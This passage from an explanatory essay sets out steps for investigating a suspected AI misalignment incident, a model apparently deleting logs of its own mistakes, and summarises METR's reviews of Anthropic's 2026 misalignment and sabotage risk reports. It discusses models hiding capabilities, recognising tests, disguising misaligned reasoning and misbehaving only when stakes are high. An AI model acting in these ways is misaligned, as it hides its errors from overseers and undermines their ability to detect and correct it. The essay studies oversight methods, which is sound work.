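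5. Compare the results with what the transcript alone shows. Give it to an investigator who hasn't seen the internal evidence, and ask for a probability of bad intent and predictions for the experiments. If this person does just as well, the internal tools added nothing, as happened to the predictors in the CHIVE study.

6. Record what remains unresolved, including the possibility that the model suspected a test. Keep the conclusion as narrow as the evidence. "This model tends to delete logs that record its mistakes during server maintenance" may be justified when "this model is deceptive" isn't.

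7. Choose each response by its cost. The company might keep the approval step permanently, send copies of all logs to a server the model can't reach, and put off a decision about retraining until it has tested other kinds of record.

An investigator can stop early if the remaining steps couldn't change the response. For example, keeping a copy of each log on a separate server protects the company whether the model was hiding something or only tidying up, and for many small incidents that will be enough. A fuller investigation is worthwhile when the model has access to things that no backup can restore, or when the same model works for thousands of other companies.

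### How METR reviewed Anthropic's evidence

Developers face a larger version of this problem when they argue that a whole model is safe. In its *Risk Report* (August 2026), Anthropic argued at length that misalignment in its models was unlikely to lead to catastrophe. It claimed that the models were unlikely to be hiding strong capabilities, that the misalignment it knew about would do little expected harm, and that severe misalignment across many situations was very unlikely to have gone unnoticed. It supported this last claim with its experience with earlier models and with deliberately adversarial training, an analysis of how it had trained the current models, and an alignment assessment. It also argued that its safeguards would probably catch much of any remaining harm.

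Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) of METR reviewed this argument in October, in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They agreed, as their best guess, that the risk of catastrophe was low, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. They gave much less weight to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that its methods would have detected a higher risk. Some examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version also led them to think that its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

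Jurkovic and colleagues could reach a conclusion about risk without deciding which account of the models' goals was right. If a model isn't capable of causing a catastrophe, the risk is low under both the benign account and the worrying one. This is a reasonable basis for deciding whether to release the models, but it is almost no evidence that they are trustworthy.

Their doubts about detection continue an earlier disagreement. In March, METR (2026) published a review of Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6. METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe was very low but not negligible. It disagreed mainly about how likely the alignment assessment was to find misalignment if there was any. Evaluation awareness might have weakened the results, and because the assessment had missed some minor misbehavior, METR thought similar behavior might remain undetected. It recommended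 deeper investigation of evaluation awareness and of misaligned reasoning that a model disguises.

Another invented example shows why sensitivity matters so much. Suppose a model has a 2% chance of being seriously misaligned before an assessment, and the assessment never flags a model that isn't. If the assessment would catch 95% of misaligned models, a clean result lowers that chance to 0.1%. If it would catch only half of them, a clean result lowers it to 1%, which is ten times as high. A reader told only that the assessment found nothing could not distinguish the two cases.

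METR also said that it would have been less confident in March if Opus 4.6 hadn't already been in public use for weeks without major incidents. This evidence is more independent than another tool from the same laboratory would be, because it doesn't depend on Anthropic's tests or on anyone's reading of activations. But it is weak evidence about rare situations, since a model that would misbehave only when the stakes were very high could easily go through several weeks of ordinary use without a major incident.

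Jurkovic and colleagues describe the October review as relatively lightweight. They based it solely on the internal version of Anthropic's report, so they could judge whether the report's conclusions followed from the evidence it presented but had little means of checking for missing evidence. Anthropic had the right to veto publication or redact any part of the review, but it made no redactions, and METR changed none of its conclusions in response to the company's comments.

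In the report, Anthropic lists limitations, including that evaluation awareness may be more common than it believes, that the models may have stronger hidden capabilities, and that capabilities and tendencies might change suddenly as models grow. The last two bear on METR's main reason for agreeing. That reason would no longer hold for a much more capable successor, and a reviewer would then have to rely on the evidence about alignment and safeguards that METR found inadequate.
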